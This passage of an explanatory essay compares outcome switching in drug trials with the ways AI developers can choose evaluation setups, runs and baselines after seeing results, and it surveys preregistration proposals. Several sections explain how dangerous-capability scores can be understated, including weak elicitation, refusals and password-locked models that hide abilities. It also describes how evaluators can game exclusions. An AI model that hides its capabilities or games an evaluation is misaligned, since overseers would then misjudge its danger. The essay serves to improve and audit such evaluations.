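The editors of *Annals* argued more convincingly that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They had reviewed the articles in question and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials. They may well have been right, since the figure of 58 trials includes any with a single missing secondary outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues did not try to show that the changes had biased the conclusions. But the guideline doesn't prohibit changes, and an editor who thinks a change is justified could ask the authors to mention it. The Oxford team did this in its own paper, reporting that two of its outcomes were not in the original protocol.

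If reviewers don't check the registry because it is inconvenient, giving them the information might help. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) tested this at 13 medical journals. The journals began with their usual practice and switched at different times to sending reviewers a sheet of information from the trial's registry entry. The researchers then checked whether the published primary outcome matched the one registered in advance.

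The information sheets did not detectably improve agreement, which was an estimated 6 percentage points lower with them (90% confidence interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher). A moderate benefit is still possible, but this is the only randomized evidence on the question, and it does not support the idea that reviewers will correct switched outcomes when given the information.

Reviewers only advise journals on whether to accept an article. In the survey by Mathieu and colleagues, 89% of the 232 reviewers who had looked at a registry said they had pointed out discrepancies to the journal, but only 20% had recommended against accepting an article because of one. A researcher who registers on time and then switches the outcome rarely faces a penalty as serious as the leading journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials.

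## How AI evaluation results can be chosen after the fact

Because every trial had a protocol or registry entry that predated the results, Goldacre's team could show that researchers had changed their outcomes. Few AI evaluations have an equivalent, so outsiders usually see only the version of a test that the developer decided to report. The developer also has more options than a drug company and can change its choice far more easily.

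### The evaluator's choices and their medical counterparts

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that could let a researcher steer an experiment on an AI model. The paper is mainly about behavioral experiments, such as those testing whether models cooperate in economic games, but most of the list applies equally to tests of ability. The table covers the choices that matter most for ability tests.

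| Choice | What the evaluator can vary | Counterpart in a drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An early or late version, with or without training to refuse harmful requests | The formulation of the drug |
| Prompt | Wording, instructions, worked examples | How doctors tell patients to take the drug |
| Tools | Web search, software, memory of earlier steps | Other treatments that patients may use |
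| Computing budget | How long the model may work on each task | Dose and length of treatment |
| Retries | How many attempts count, and what happens after a refusal | Repeated measurements, and the handling of dropouts |
| Question format | One correct answer, several, or a written reply | The scale used to measure symptoms |
| Grader | An answer key, a human expert or another AI model | Who assesses patients, and whether they know the treatment |
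| Metric | Average score, or share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries | Average change, or share of patients who responded |
| Baseline | An older model, a rival's model or human experts | The comparator |
| Benchmarks reported | All the tests, or only some | The outcomes and trials that the company publishes |

AI evaluations differ from clinical trials in how quickly they can be rerun. A drug company that wants to test a higher dose has to run another trial, which may take years. An AI evaluator can raise the computing budget and often have a new score the same day. Most of the choices in the upper half of the table correspond to trial design decisions, which a sponsor has to make before it sees any data. An AI evaluator can make these choices after seeing a result, which makes it much harder to tell an unfair design from a switched outcome.

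An ordinary benchmark's questions are fixed, but evaluators can still choose which checkpoint to test, what tools it can use and how long it can run. Vaccaro thinks these benchmarks leave less room for choosing results after the fact than behavioral experiments do, because the questions and scoring rules are fixed.

### The lowest of five runs

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The model's true score, meaning its average over endless repetitions, is 55%. Single runs vary around that average with a standard error of 4 points, about right for a test of 155 unrelated questions. The threshold is 1.25 standard errors below the true score, so a single run scores below 50% 11% of the time.

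If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a result below the threshold is 1 − 0.894⁵, or 43%. With 20 runs it would be 89%. The developer can do this without inventing any scores, and may even have a plausible complaint about each run it set aside, such as a slow server or a badly worded prompt.

On average, the lowest of the five scores would be about 50.3% and the highest about 59.7%. The developer could put the lowest in a safety report and the highest in an advertisement, and both would be real results.

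These figures assume that the runs are independent. Five runs on the same questions are all affected by which questions the test contains, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the 43% falls to about 30%. If the runs are independent, reporting the average of all five would nearly solve the problem, because the average would fall below the threshold only 0.3% of the time.

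Averaging runs doesn't correct for weak elicitation. Suppose a poor prompt lowers the model's true score from 55% to 48%. A single run then falls below the threshold 69% of the time, and the average of many runs almost always does, so more runs would only make the developer more confident in a misleading result.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much one study's conclusions could depend on such choices. It tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number they just saw pull their next estimate toward it. The simulation had 2,430 versions of the experiment, combining nine models, three background instructions, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results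 ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

A researcher could therefore report that models share this human bias, lack it or have the opposite one. Testing several models wouldn't necessarily prevent this. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a researcher could choose three that agree and present the agreement as evidence that the effect is general.

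The full range slightly overstates the problem, because some of the 2,430 results will be extreme by chance and some of the variation must reflect real differences between models and between questions. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether models are subject to anchoring.

### A virology test in two formats

A real case involves only one of these choices, the question format. In the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, models must work out what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compare the results for OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*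 (2025).

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Pick all the correct answers (SecureBio's tests) | 35% | 44% |

The newer model seems no better at virology than the older one in the first format, but scores nine points higher in the second. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so it could no longer separate the two models.

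OpenAI probably didn't choose the easier format to hide the improvement from o1 to o3. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI stated which format it had used. The easier format also made both models look more capable than the harder one would have, and a developer hoping to look safe would want the opposite. The questions differed slightly between the two versions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

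### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten over three months. Academic laboratories tested none privately, and Singh, Nan and colleagues suspect that only certain companies knew private testing was available.

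To find out how much this might help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

The scores of the two identical copies differed only by luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which would imply a standard error of about 10 if the margins are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above their true level on average. The gain should be larger when the versions really differ, but the paper gives inconsistent simulation results for its size, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

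Some of this gain may be deserved, because a developer that tries 27 versions and releases the best one has given its customers a better product. However, the Arena did not guarantee that the public could use the version on the leaderboard, and even if they could, the winning score would still include some luck.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta gained. They disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They accept that developers can legitimately use private testing to get feedback on a model without announcing it, but they object to hiding the other versions' scores afterward. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be to run trials of 27 slightly different pills and publish only the most successful trial.

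### How the test setup changed an ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tests models with a deliberately simple setup to compare them fairly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest material once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead. The score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

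The foundation later tested OpenAI's next flagship model with both its standard setup and one adapted to keep the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives these scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
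| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%, the highest number in the table. The adapted setup added 37 points to the best standard score, while choosing the best effort level within that setup added at most 1.5 points. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, again only with the adapted setup.

OpenAI has a good argument for testing with the settings it uses in its own products, because a customer would want to know how the model performs there. A researcher comparing several companies' models might still prefer the simple setup. If a score is reported without its setup, readers can't tell which one produced it.

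This problem is more worrying in dangerous-capability evaluations, where a developer may prefer a low score. Changing two settings tripled the score, and a difference that large could easily decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI discovered the problem because the original score seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A developer has less reason to question a low score on a weapons test, and could overlook a bad setting in good faith.

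An earlier ARC test shows the effect of two other choices, how much computing to use and which version of the model to test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% within the usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

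### Weak rivals, old models and missing experts

Drug companies sometimes tested a rival's antipsychotic at a poor dose. An AI developer can do something similar by running its own model with the best settings and comparing it with a rival's result under ordinary ones. After OpenAI changed the settings, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol had the benefit of the two extra settings. The two models were probably tested on different puzzles too. OpenAI's figure was for the public set, while Opus 5's score seems to come from the official test, because it was four times the previous record and Sol had scored 7.8% on that test.

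François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted OpenAI's settings because they were available to every customer and had not been designed for the puzzles. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. This seems reasonable for a public benchmark, but it would not be enough for a reader who wants to know which model is better, because the reader can't tell from the settings how the rival would have done with equally careful preparation.

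A developer can also compare a model only with its own predecessors, as Google DeepMind did in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of biology and chemistry. The new model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on every test, but readers could learn little about the danger from that. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

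A human baseline can also mislead. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the virology test's questions in their own specialties. The virologists took the harder version of the test, so their score should be compared with o3's 44% on that version rather than its 59% on the easier one. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the same mismatch in their chart of Gemini's results.

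In an uplift study, the result depends on what the control group may use instead of the model. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with only a search engine, 25% with last year's AI model and 30% with the new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with a search engine, but raises it by only a fifth over last year's model. If a developer always used the previous model as its baseline, small increases could add up to a large one that no single study showed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether people in the baseline have AI assistance. It also warns that people in the control group may secretly use an AI model, which would make the tested model look less helpful than it is.

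### What model reports leave out

Readers could take many of these choices into account if developers described them. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to check how fully three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025 did so: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of the three gave full details of elicitation or an example question from the tests. None said concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's danger. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how the results would combine into an overall judgment. If a model passes four tests and fails three, a developer that has not set a rule for combining results in advance can decide afterward which tests matter.

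Even a published threshold may be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg examined one from a study of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic would consider the additional risk significant if the model improved people's performance fivefold. People with only internet access had scored 25%, so meeting the threshold would take a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain in the report whether scores could exceed 100%.

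Reports also often don't make clear which checkpoint was tested. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a weapons test even though it can produce the answers, and someone who gets around the refusals could obtain them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed reports on models from 2024 and found that companies rarely gave results both with and without such safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. OpenAI did report results for both versions of o1.

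Developers have reasons for leaving information out of their reports. Reed and colleagues mention that elicitation details could help attackers or competitors, and that a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is immature. These reasons explain some of the omissions, but Ho and Berg doubt that secrecy for safety explains all of them, because reports also leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores.

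For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The collection has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but that field was empty for every benchmark.

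Most of these results come from ordinary benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about how developers handle dangerous-capability evaluations. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) look at safety claims more directly in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They describe Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as unusually cooperative disclosure, with a technical report, a risk report and separate tests by outside institutes. But key sections of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests its safety claims depended on.

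### Whether developers have steered their results

The virology scores, the ARC setups and Vaccaro's simulation show that an evaluator's choices can change a result, but not that any developer made those choices to get the result it wanted. The strongest evidence of actual selection is from Chatbot Arena, where companies tested many versions and published few scores, but the private scores are missing. None of these sources includes internal documents like those from Study 329.

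Ho and Berg also mention developers' incentive to find little biological risk. Four of the eight companies they examined in June 2025 had published no evidence that they had tested for such risks. But developers sometimes act against this incentive. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, although it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive. Ho and Berg, who criticize much of the evidence, think the decision was largely justified.

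Once a model is on sale, outsiders can often repeat a test themselves, as SecureBio did with o1 and o3, for far less than critics of a drug company would spend repeating a trial. This is still rare. In the collection assembled by Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the limit doesn't allow for sampling error.

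Independent tests could help distinguish innocent differences in scores from developers steering the results, much as Turner's team did by looking at the direction of the changes in antidepressant trials. If developers choose whichever setup suits them, their scores should usually be higher than outsiders' on commercial benchmarks and lower on dangerous-capability evaluations. Carelessness alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Dangerous-capability scores are harder to compare, because the questions are often secret and outsiders can seldom test a version of the model without safeguards.

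## What an AI evaluation plan would have to fix in advance

Outsiders who can't repeat a secret test could still compare its result with a plan the developer wrote before running the test. Several groups have proposed such plans for AI evaluations, but disagree, mainly about how much of a test anyone can specify before trying the model.

### Existing proposals

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Under their protocol, PREP-Eval, evaluators register the plan produced by the first three phases in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. They can publish the plan, share it with a secure third party or keep it private. When they finish, they add a report that explains any deviations from the plan.

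PREP-Eval leaves developers much freedom. It doesn't cover how results should affect the decision to release a model, so a developer could follow every step without committing to act on the results. It also has evaluators look through the finished data for unexpected patterns and "adjust the analysis plan". They have to disclose the adjustment, but they make it after seeing the scores. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory does to test a frontier model.

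Vaccaro asks researchers to record the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the limits on computing and retries, and the rule for handling refusals. If another AI model grades the answers, they should record its version and instructions too. They would also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot tests, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the final plan. A researcher who wants to test several prompts or models would have to list them all beforehand and report them all afterward.

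STREAM, the checklist that Reed's team used to grade model reports, focuses more on what a developer concludes from its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's danger. For full credit, developers must also state whether they registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the paper's invented example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise its risk rating if the model meets three of five conditions, one of which is improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A developer bound by such a rule couldn't decide after the fact which tests mattered. But as the requirement is worded, a report could apparently earn full credit by stating that the developer had registered nothing.

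*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institution RAND, offers broader advice on designing, running and documenting evaluations. Carro and colleagues report that it recommends preregistration as a gold standard but gives few details on how to do it, and they have the same complaint about STREAM.

Britain's AI Security Institute already preregisters its own tests. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a plan that staff complete before they get access to a model. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring and headline claims staff expect to make, and they also draft the report in advance. It includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts, tools and settings, which staff work out once they can use the model.

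| Proposal | What the plan fixes | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Goals, methods and analysis | The public, a third party or only the evaluators | Before data collection |
| Vaccaro | Exact models and prompts, exclusions, analysis, pilot history | Users of a research registry | Before data collection |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Results that would change the risk conclusion | The public or a credible third party | Before the evaluation |
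| RAND | The analysis | Few details | Design stage |
| UK AISI | Tasks, scoring, elicitation guidelines, draft report | Staff and outside advisers | Before access to the model |

Carro and colleagues consider PREP-Eval a poor fit for very short timelines, but the British institute preregisters largely because its timelines are short. A developer may give the institute only a few weeks with a model before release, and staff who have already designed the test can spend that time running it. Both views make sense because the institute can prepare its tests long before it knows which model it will test, which a team facing an unfamiliar problem can't do.

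Official bodies have begun to endorse preregistration. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, calls it best practice. However, the paper's definition closely follows the British institute's wording, and Britain belongs to the network, so the endorsement is hardly independent.

### A complete record for a cyberattack test

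The invented record below combines parts of these proposals. In it, a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks well enough to need extra safeguards.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | Version 1, deposited on March 2; final test to begin on April 20 |
| Question | Can the model break into a typical company network with little human help? |
| Consequence | Unless the test rules this out, the developer will delay release until it has added the safeguards in its published policy |
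| Assumptions | A model that can't solve half of these tasks can't carry out a real attack; six weeks of elicitation will bring out most of what attackers could |
| Model | Checkpoint 88, in a version without training to refuse harmful requests; further training requires a new test |
| Tasks | 300 tasks in which the model must find a hidden code in a computer system; an outside custodian randomly assigns 100 to development and 200 to the final test |
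| Elicitation | Four security engineers, six weeks and $500,000 of computing; each week they fix the most common causes of failure on the development tasks |
| Stopping rule | Stop early only if two weeks in a row each add fewer than three solved development tasks; if the sixth week adds three or more, the test can't rule out the danger |
| Final setup | The engineers deposit their final prompts, tools and settings before the custodian releases the test tasks |
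| Budget per task | Computing worth twice the cost of a human expert's time; one scored attempt |
| Scoring | Automatic: solved if the model submits the correct code |
| Crashes and refusals | Fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as solved |
| Primary outcome | Share of the 200 test tasks solved |
| Secondary outcomes | Share solved at each of five difficulty levels; the previous model's score under the same procedure |
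| Analysis | Two-sided 95% confidence interval from the usual normal formula, calculated once, after all 200 tasks |
| Decision rule | The test rules out the danger only if the upper bound is below 50% |
| Unplanned findings | May raise the risk rating but not lower it |
| Pilot history | The engineers tried 14 prompts with the previous model, on older tasks; nobody has run the new model on any of the 300 tasks |
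| Publication | This table at once; tasks and attack methods stay with the custodian; results within 30 days of the test, whatever they are |
| Declaration | The head of testing confirms that the final test has not begun |

A critic could object to several entries in the table. For example, allowing a single attempt per task may understate the danger, since an attacker could try the same break-in many times. Because the developer publishes the table in March, it has time to correct the design before the test.

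The row of assumptions follows Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind a reassuring result. A low score on this test is reassuring only if a model couldn't carry out a real attack without being able to do tasks like these. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't yet justify many such assumptions, especially for AI systems acting on their own, and shouldn't use test results to argue that a model is safe until they can. Listing an assumption gives reviewers a definite claim to challenge, though the assumption may still be false.

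The record sets aside a larger share of its tasks for the final test than NAAIMES suggests. The network's starting point is 70 to 80% of tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, so a 200-task test would require a pool of about 670 to 1,000. It adds that the absolute numbers usually matter more than the percentages. The developer in the example has only 300 tasks and puts most of them in the final test to make the score more precise.

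### When a score rules out the danger

If the model solves 84 of the 200 tasks, or 42%, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The upper bound is 1.96 standard errors above the score, at 49%, so the test rules out the danger. If the model solves 90 tasks, or 45%, the upper bound is 52%. This score is also below the threshold, but it is too uncertain to rule out the danger.

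This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a noninferiority trial makes a drug company show that its drug isn't much worse than the old one. A developer might prefer to treat the model as safe until the lower bound passes 50%. The next table compares the two rules.

| Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval | Rule in the record | Burden of proof reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 42% | 35 to 49% | Danger ruled out | Treated as safe |
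| 90 | 45% | 38 to 52% | Not ruled out | Treated as safe |
| 112 | 56% | 49 to 63% | Not ruled out | Treated as safe |
| 116 | 58% | 51 to 65% | Not ruled out | Treated as dangerous |

The choice also affects how good a test the developer will want to run. With the burden reversed, a small, imprecise test helps the developer, since a model that solved 14 of 20 tasks would still count as safe. Under the rule in the record, the developer does better with a larger test, because the model can solve a higher share of the tasks before the test fails to rule out the danger. The limit is 22 of 60 tasks (37%), compared with 86 of 200 (43%).

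This caution disadvantages developers whose models are somewhat below the threshold, because those models can still fail. With 200 test tasks, a model with a true ability of exactly 50% has about a 3% chance of passing, one at 45% passes 31% of the time, and one at 40% passes 83% of the time. The developer could raise the pass rate at 45% to about 81% by writing 800 tasks.

These calculations treat the tasks as unrelated and randomly drawn from a larger pool, so they understate the uncertainty if many tasks involve the same software flaw. The upper bound also depends on the formula. At 86 solved tasks, the usual formula gives 49.9%, while an exact calculation gives about 50.2%. A developer with that score could choose either formula if it hadn't registered one in advance.

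METR's (2024) example protocol for testing how well AI models can act on their own has a similar rule. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, the evaluators must either treat the model as above it or run all the tasks again, with a correction for stopping early. Without the correction, they could keep rerunning the tasks until they got a lucky result. The invented record avoids this problem by allowing only one analysis.

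The 50% threshold itself is harder to justify, because that requires showing how scores on these tasks relate to harm in the world. METR declined to recommend a general way of matching scores to safeguards, since it didn't yet have one it felt able to defend. UK AISI said it was a long-term goal to define in advance which results would exceed each threshold. Registering a threshold prevents the developer from changing it later, but the threshold may still have been a guess.

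### Finding the best prompt without rewriting the test

Vaccaro's requirement to register every prompt word for word suits a study of how a model responds to a particular question, but a dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model can do when someone skilled is trying to get the most out of it. Nobody knows the best prompt before trying the model, and good testers change their approach as they learn how it fails. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that better elicitation can improve results as much as using 5 to 20 times the computing power in training.

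A fixed protocol could make a model look much weaker than it is. If OpenAI had registered its original settings for the ARC puzzles and kept to them, it would have reported about a third of the score it later achieved. A developer hoping for a low score on a test of weapons-related capabilities could use its registered plan as an excuse not to try better methods.

One solution is to fix in advance how the engineers will search for a good setup, how much effort they will put in and when they will stop. METR (2024) gives such a procedure in its elicitation guidelines. Engineers run the model on development tasks, look for the main causes of failure, fix them and repeat. They stop when they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing.

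Under METR's guidelines, how engineers handle a failure depends on its cause. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability, as when the software cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Engineers must correct these failures even during the final test. If the model reasons badly about a difficult technical concept, engineers try to improve its reasoning on the development tasks but do not correct any failures that remain. Other failures involve a tradeoff. For example, a model may run out of budget on one task if it checks every step, but make more mistakes on another if it checks less. Engineers may fix these failures on the development tasks or correct them whenever they appear. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

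Engineers can register both a search procedure and the exact prompts it produces if they register in two stages. Vaccaro allows staged plans as long as researchers write the rules for moving between stages in advance. In the invented record, the March plan describes the search procedure, and the engineers deposit the final prompts in April, before they see the test tasks. A reader can then check that the test used the prompts the engineers chose during development.

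The engineers could still go through the motions. It is easy to register six weeks of work, but much harder to register skill or enthusiasm. METR suggests several checks:

- The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.
- A third party reads the records of failed runs and checks that the evaluators were entitled to leave each failure uncorrected.
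- Another team tries to get a significantly higher score.
- The evaluators try their procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether they can bring out the ability without it.

The last two are the most convincing because they test whether the search works, while reading the records can show only that the engineers followed the rules.

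### Development tasks and test tasks

Engineers can do less with this freedom if they can't see the test tasks. NAAIMES recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five for exploring how the model behaves, a larger set for tuning the setup, and a final set that nobody looks at until the tuning is finished. It calls tuning on the final set "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

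Evaluators usually keep tuning tasks separate from test tasks because tuning on the test tasks makes a model look more capable than it is. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that at least errs on the side of caution. But a developer that could see the test scores while tuning could also choose a prompt that happened to score badly, which would make the model look less capable than it is. Leaving the test tasks with a custodian prevents both errors.

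Separating development tasks from test tasks has a drawback, because a setup that works well on the development tasks may fail on the test tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign, particularly if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, evaluators should also try a setup less closely fitted to the development tasks.

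### Findings that nobody planned

Suppose a week after the test, an engineer gives the model a new software tool and it solves 120 of the 200 tasks. In a drug trial, researchers would normally treat an unplanned success as a reason to run another trial. But an attacker could start using the same tool immediately, so the record allows the developer to raise the risk rating at once. If the engineer instead found a reason to think the model was less capable than its score suggested, the developer would have to register and run a new test before lowering the rating. On a commercial benchmark, where the developer wants a high score, the rule would have to be reversed, so that the developer needed a new test before raising the score rather than lowering it.

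METR applies the same principle to smaller decisions, such as which runs to exclude or repeat because of technical faults. Researchers may use their judgment, but not in a way that lowers the total score. If the score falls significantly after they remove or redo runs, METR considers this evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

A rule that works in only one direction will cause some false alarms. If engineers tried 20 more setups that were no better than the original, a model with a true ability of 40% would score about 46% on the best of them by chance, assuming that chance affected each setup independently. That would be enough to undo a favorable result. The developer can correct the error with a new test, so a false alarm mostly causes delay.

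A more serious objection is that the rule discourages the developer from testing further once the model has passed, because any further finding can only count against the model. The minimum effort specified in the record helps until then, but afterward only outsiders have much reason to keep testing.

METR thinks the right response to a model crossing a threshold will often be to pause and build a better test, because early tests are deliberately cautious. But the developer would then be designing the new test under commercial pressure, knowing which result it needs. METR wants independent experts and, where possible, the public to examine new tests, and regards creating a trustworthy process for updating them as a key unsolved problem.

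### Plans that have to stay secret

Publishing a whole plan can be a bad idea. If the tasks become public, their solutions may end up in the next model's training data, and a description of how the engineers got around a model's safeguards could help attackers. Most of the invented record carries no such risk, so the developer can publish its decision rule, budget and outcomes immediately. Only the tasks and attack methods need to go in a sealed registration, which the developer either deposits with a third party or fixes with a cryptographic fingerprint.

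A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. The common formula SHA-256 produces a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. The developer publishes the code on a dated page it doesn't control and keeps the file secret. When it later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm the file hasn't changed.

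If the file is short and predictable, an outsider could discover its contents by calculating fingerprints for every likely version until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file. A developer could also cheat by publishing ten fingerprints for ten plans, with thresholds from 30 to 75%, and later revealing only a plan that its model had satisfied. A registry would therefore have to list every fingerprint under the name of the test and allow only one current plan per test.

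A third party that can read the full plan can object to a weak test before the developer runs it, count how many plans the developer has deposited and compare the plan with the result. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the model report, share them with an independent body such as a government institute and publish a statement from that body. The public then has to trust the third party's competence and independence.

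Sealed plans should also be made public eventually. Carro and colleagues note that in many research registries, a plan can stay hidden until the researchers decide to release it. A developer with that choice could keep inconvenient plans sealed forever, much as drug companies left failed trials unpublished. A custodian could instead release each plan on a date set at registration. If the developer fingerprints each part of a plan separately, the custodian can release the analysis rules while keeping the tasks secret for reuse.

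| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Once the file is public, that this exact file existed by a certain date | Whether there were other plans, and whether this one was any good |
| Deposit with a third party | That someone outside the company has the plan, and can vouch for its contents and date | Whether the third party read it carefully and is independent |
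| Later release | What the plan contained, so that anyone can compare it with the result | Whether the date is genuine, unless the developer also used one of the other methods |

None of these methods can show that the developer hadn't already run the test in private before registering it.

### What to do about deviations

The proposals all allow evaluators to change their plans. Carro and colleagues and Vaccaro accept deviations if the evaluators disclose and explain them, and McCaslin and colleagues let a developer change its registered interpretation if the report acknowledges the change. A disclosed deviation can still reverse the result, so disclosure isn't enough for a test that decides whether a model goes on sale, though it may be enough for a research paper, whose readers can make up their own minds.

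In the invented test, the model solves 84 of 200 tasks, and the engineers then discover that eight of the tasks it failed were broken. If they count the broken tasks as failures, the score is 42% with an upper bound of 49%, and the test rules out the danger. If they drop them, the score is 44% (84 of 192) with an upper bound of 51%, and the test doesn't rule it out. Either choice would sound reasonable in a report, so the record requires in advance that the engineers repair and rerun broken tasks or count them as solved.

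Whether a deviation that the plan doesn't anticipate is acceptable depends mostly on what people knew when they made it. Before the custodian releases the test tasks, the developer can amend the plan fairly freely, as long as every version stays on record with its date. SmithKline Beecham's reduction of the patient target in Study 329 was acceptable for the same reason. For each change made after the test begins, the report should state who made it, when, and which scores they had seen, and should give the result with and without the change. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators keep records of every setting they tried and discarded, which would make an undisclosed change easier to find.

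Some deviations that favor the developer will be justified. Suppose the model solves 90 of 200 tasks, or 45%, and the engineers then discover that solutions to ten of those 90 were online before its training. Excluding the ten lowers the score to 80 out of 190, or 42%, and the upper bound from 52% to 49%. The model may well have memorized those answers. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorization before excluding a task, such as long passages that match a published solution.

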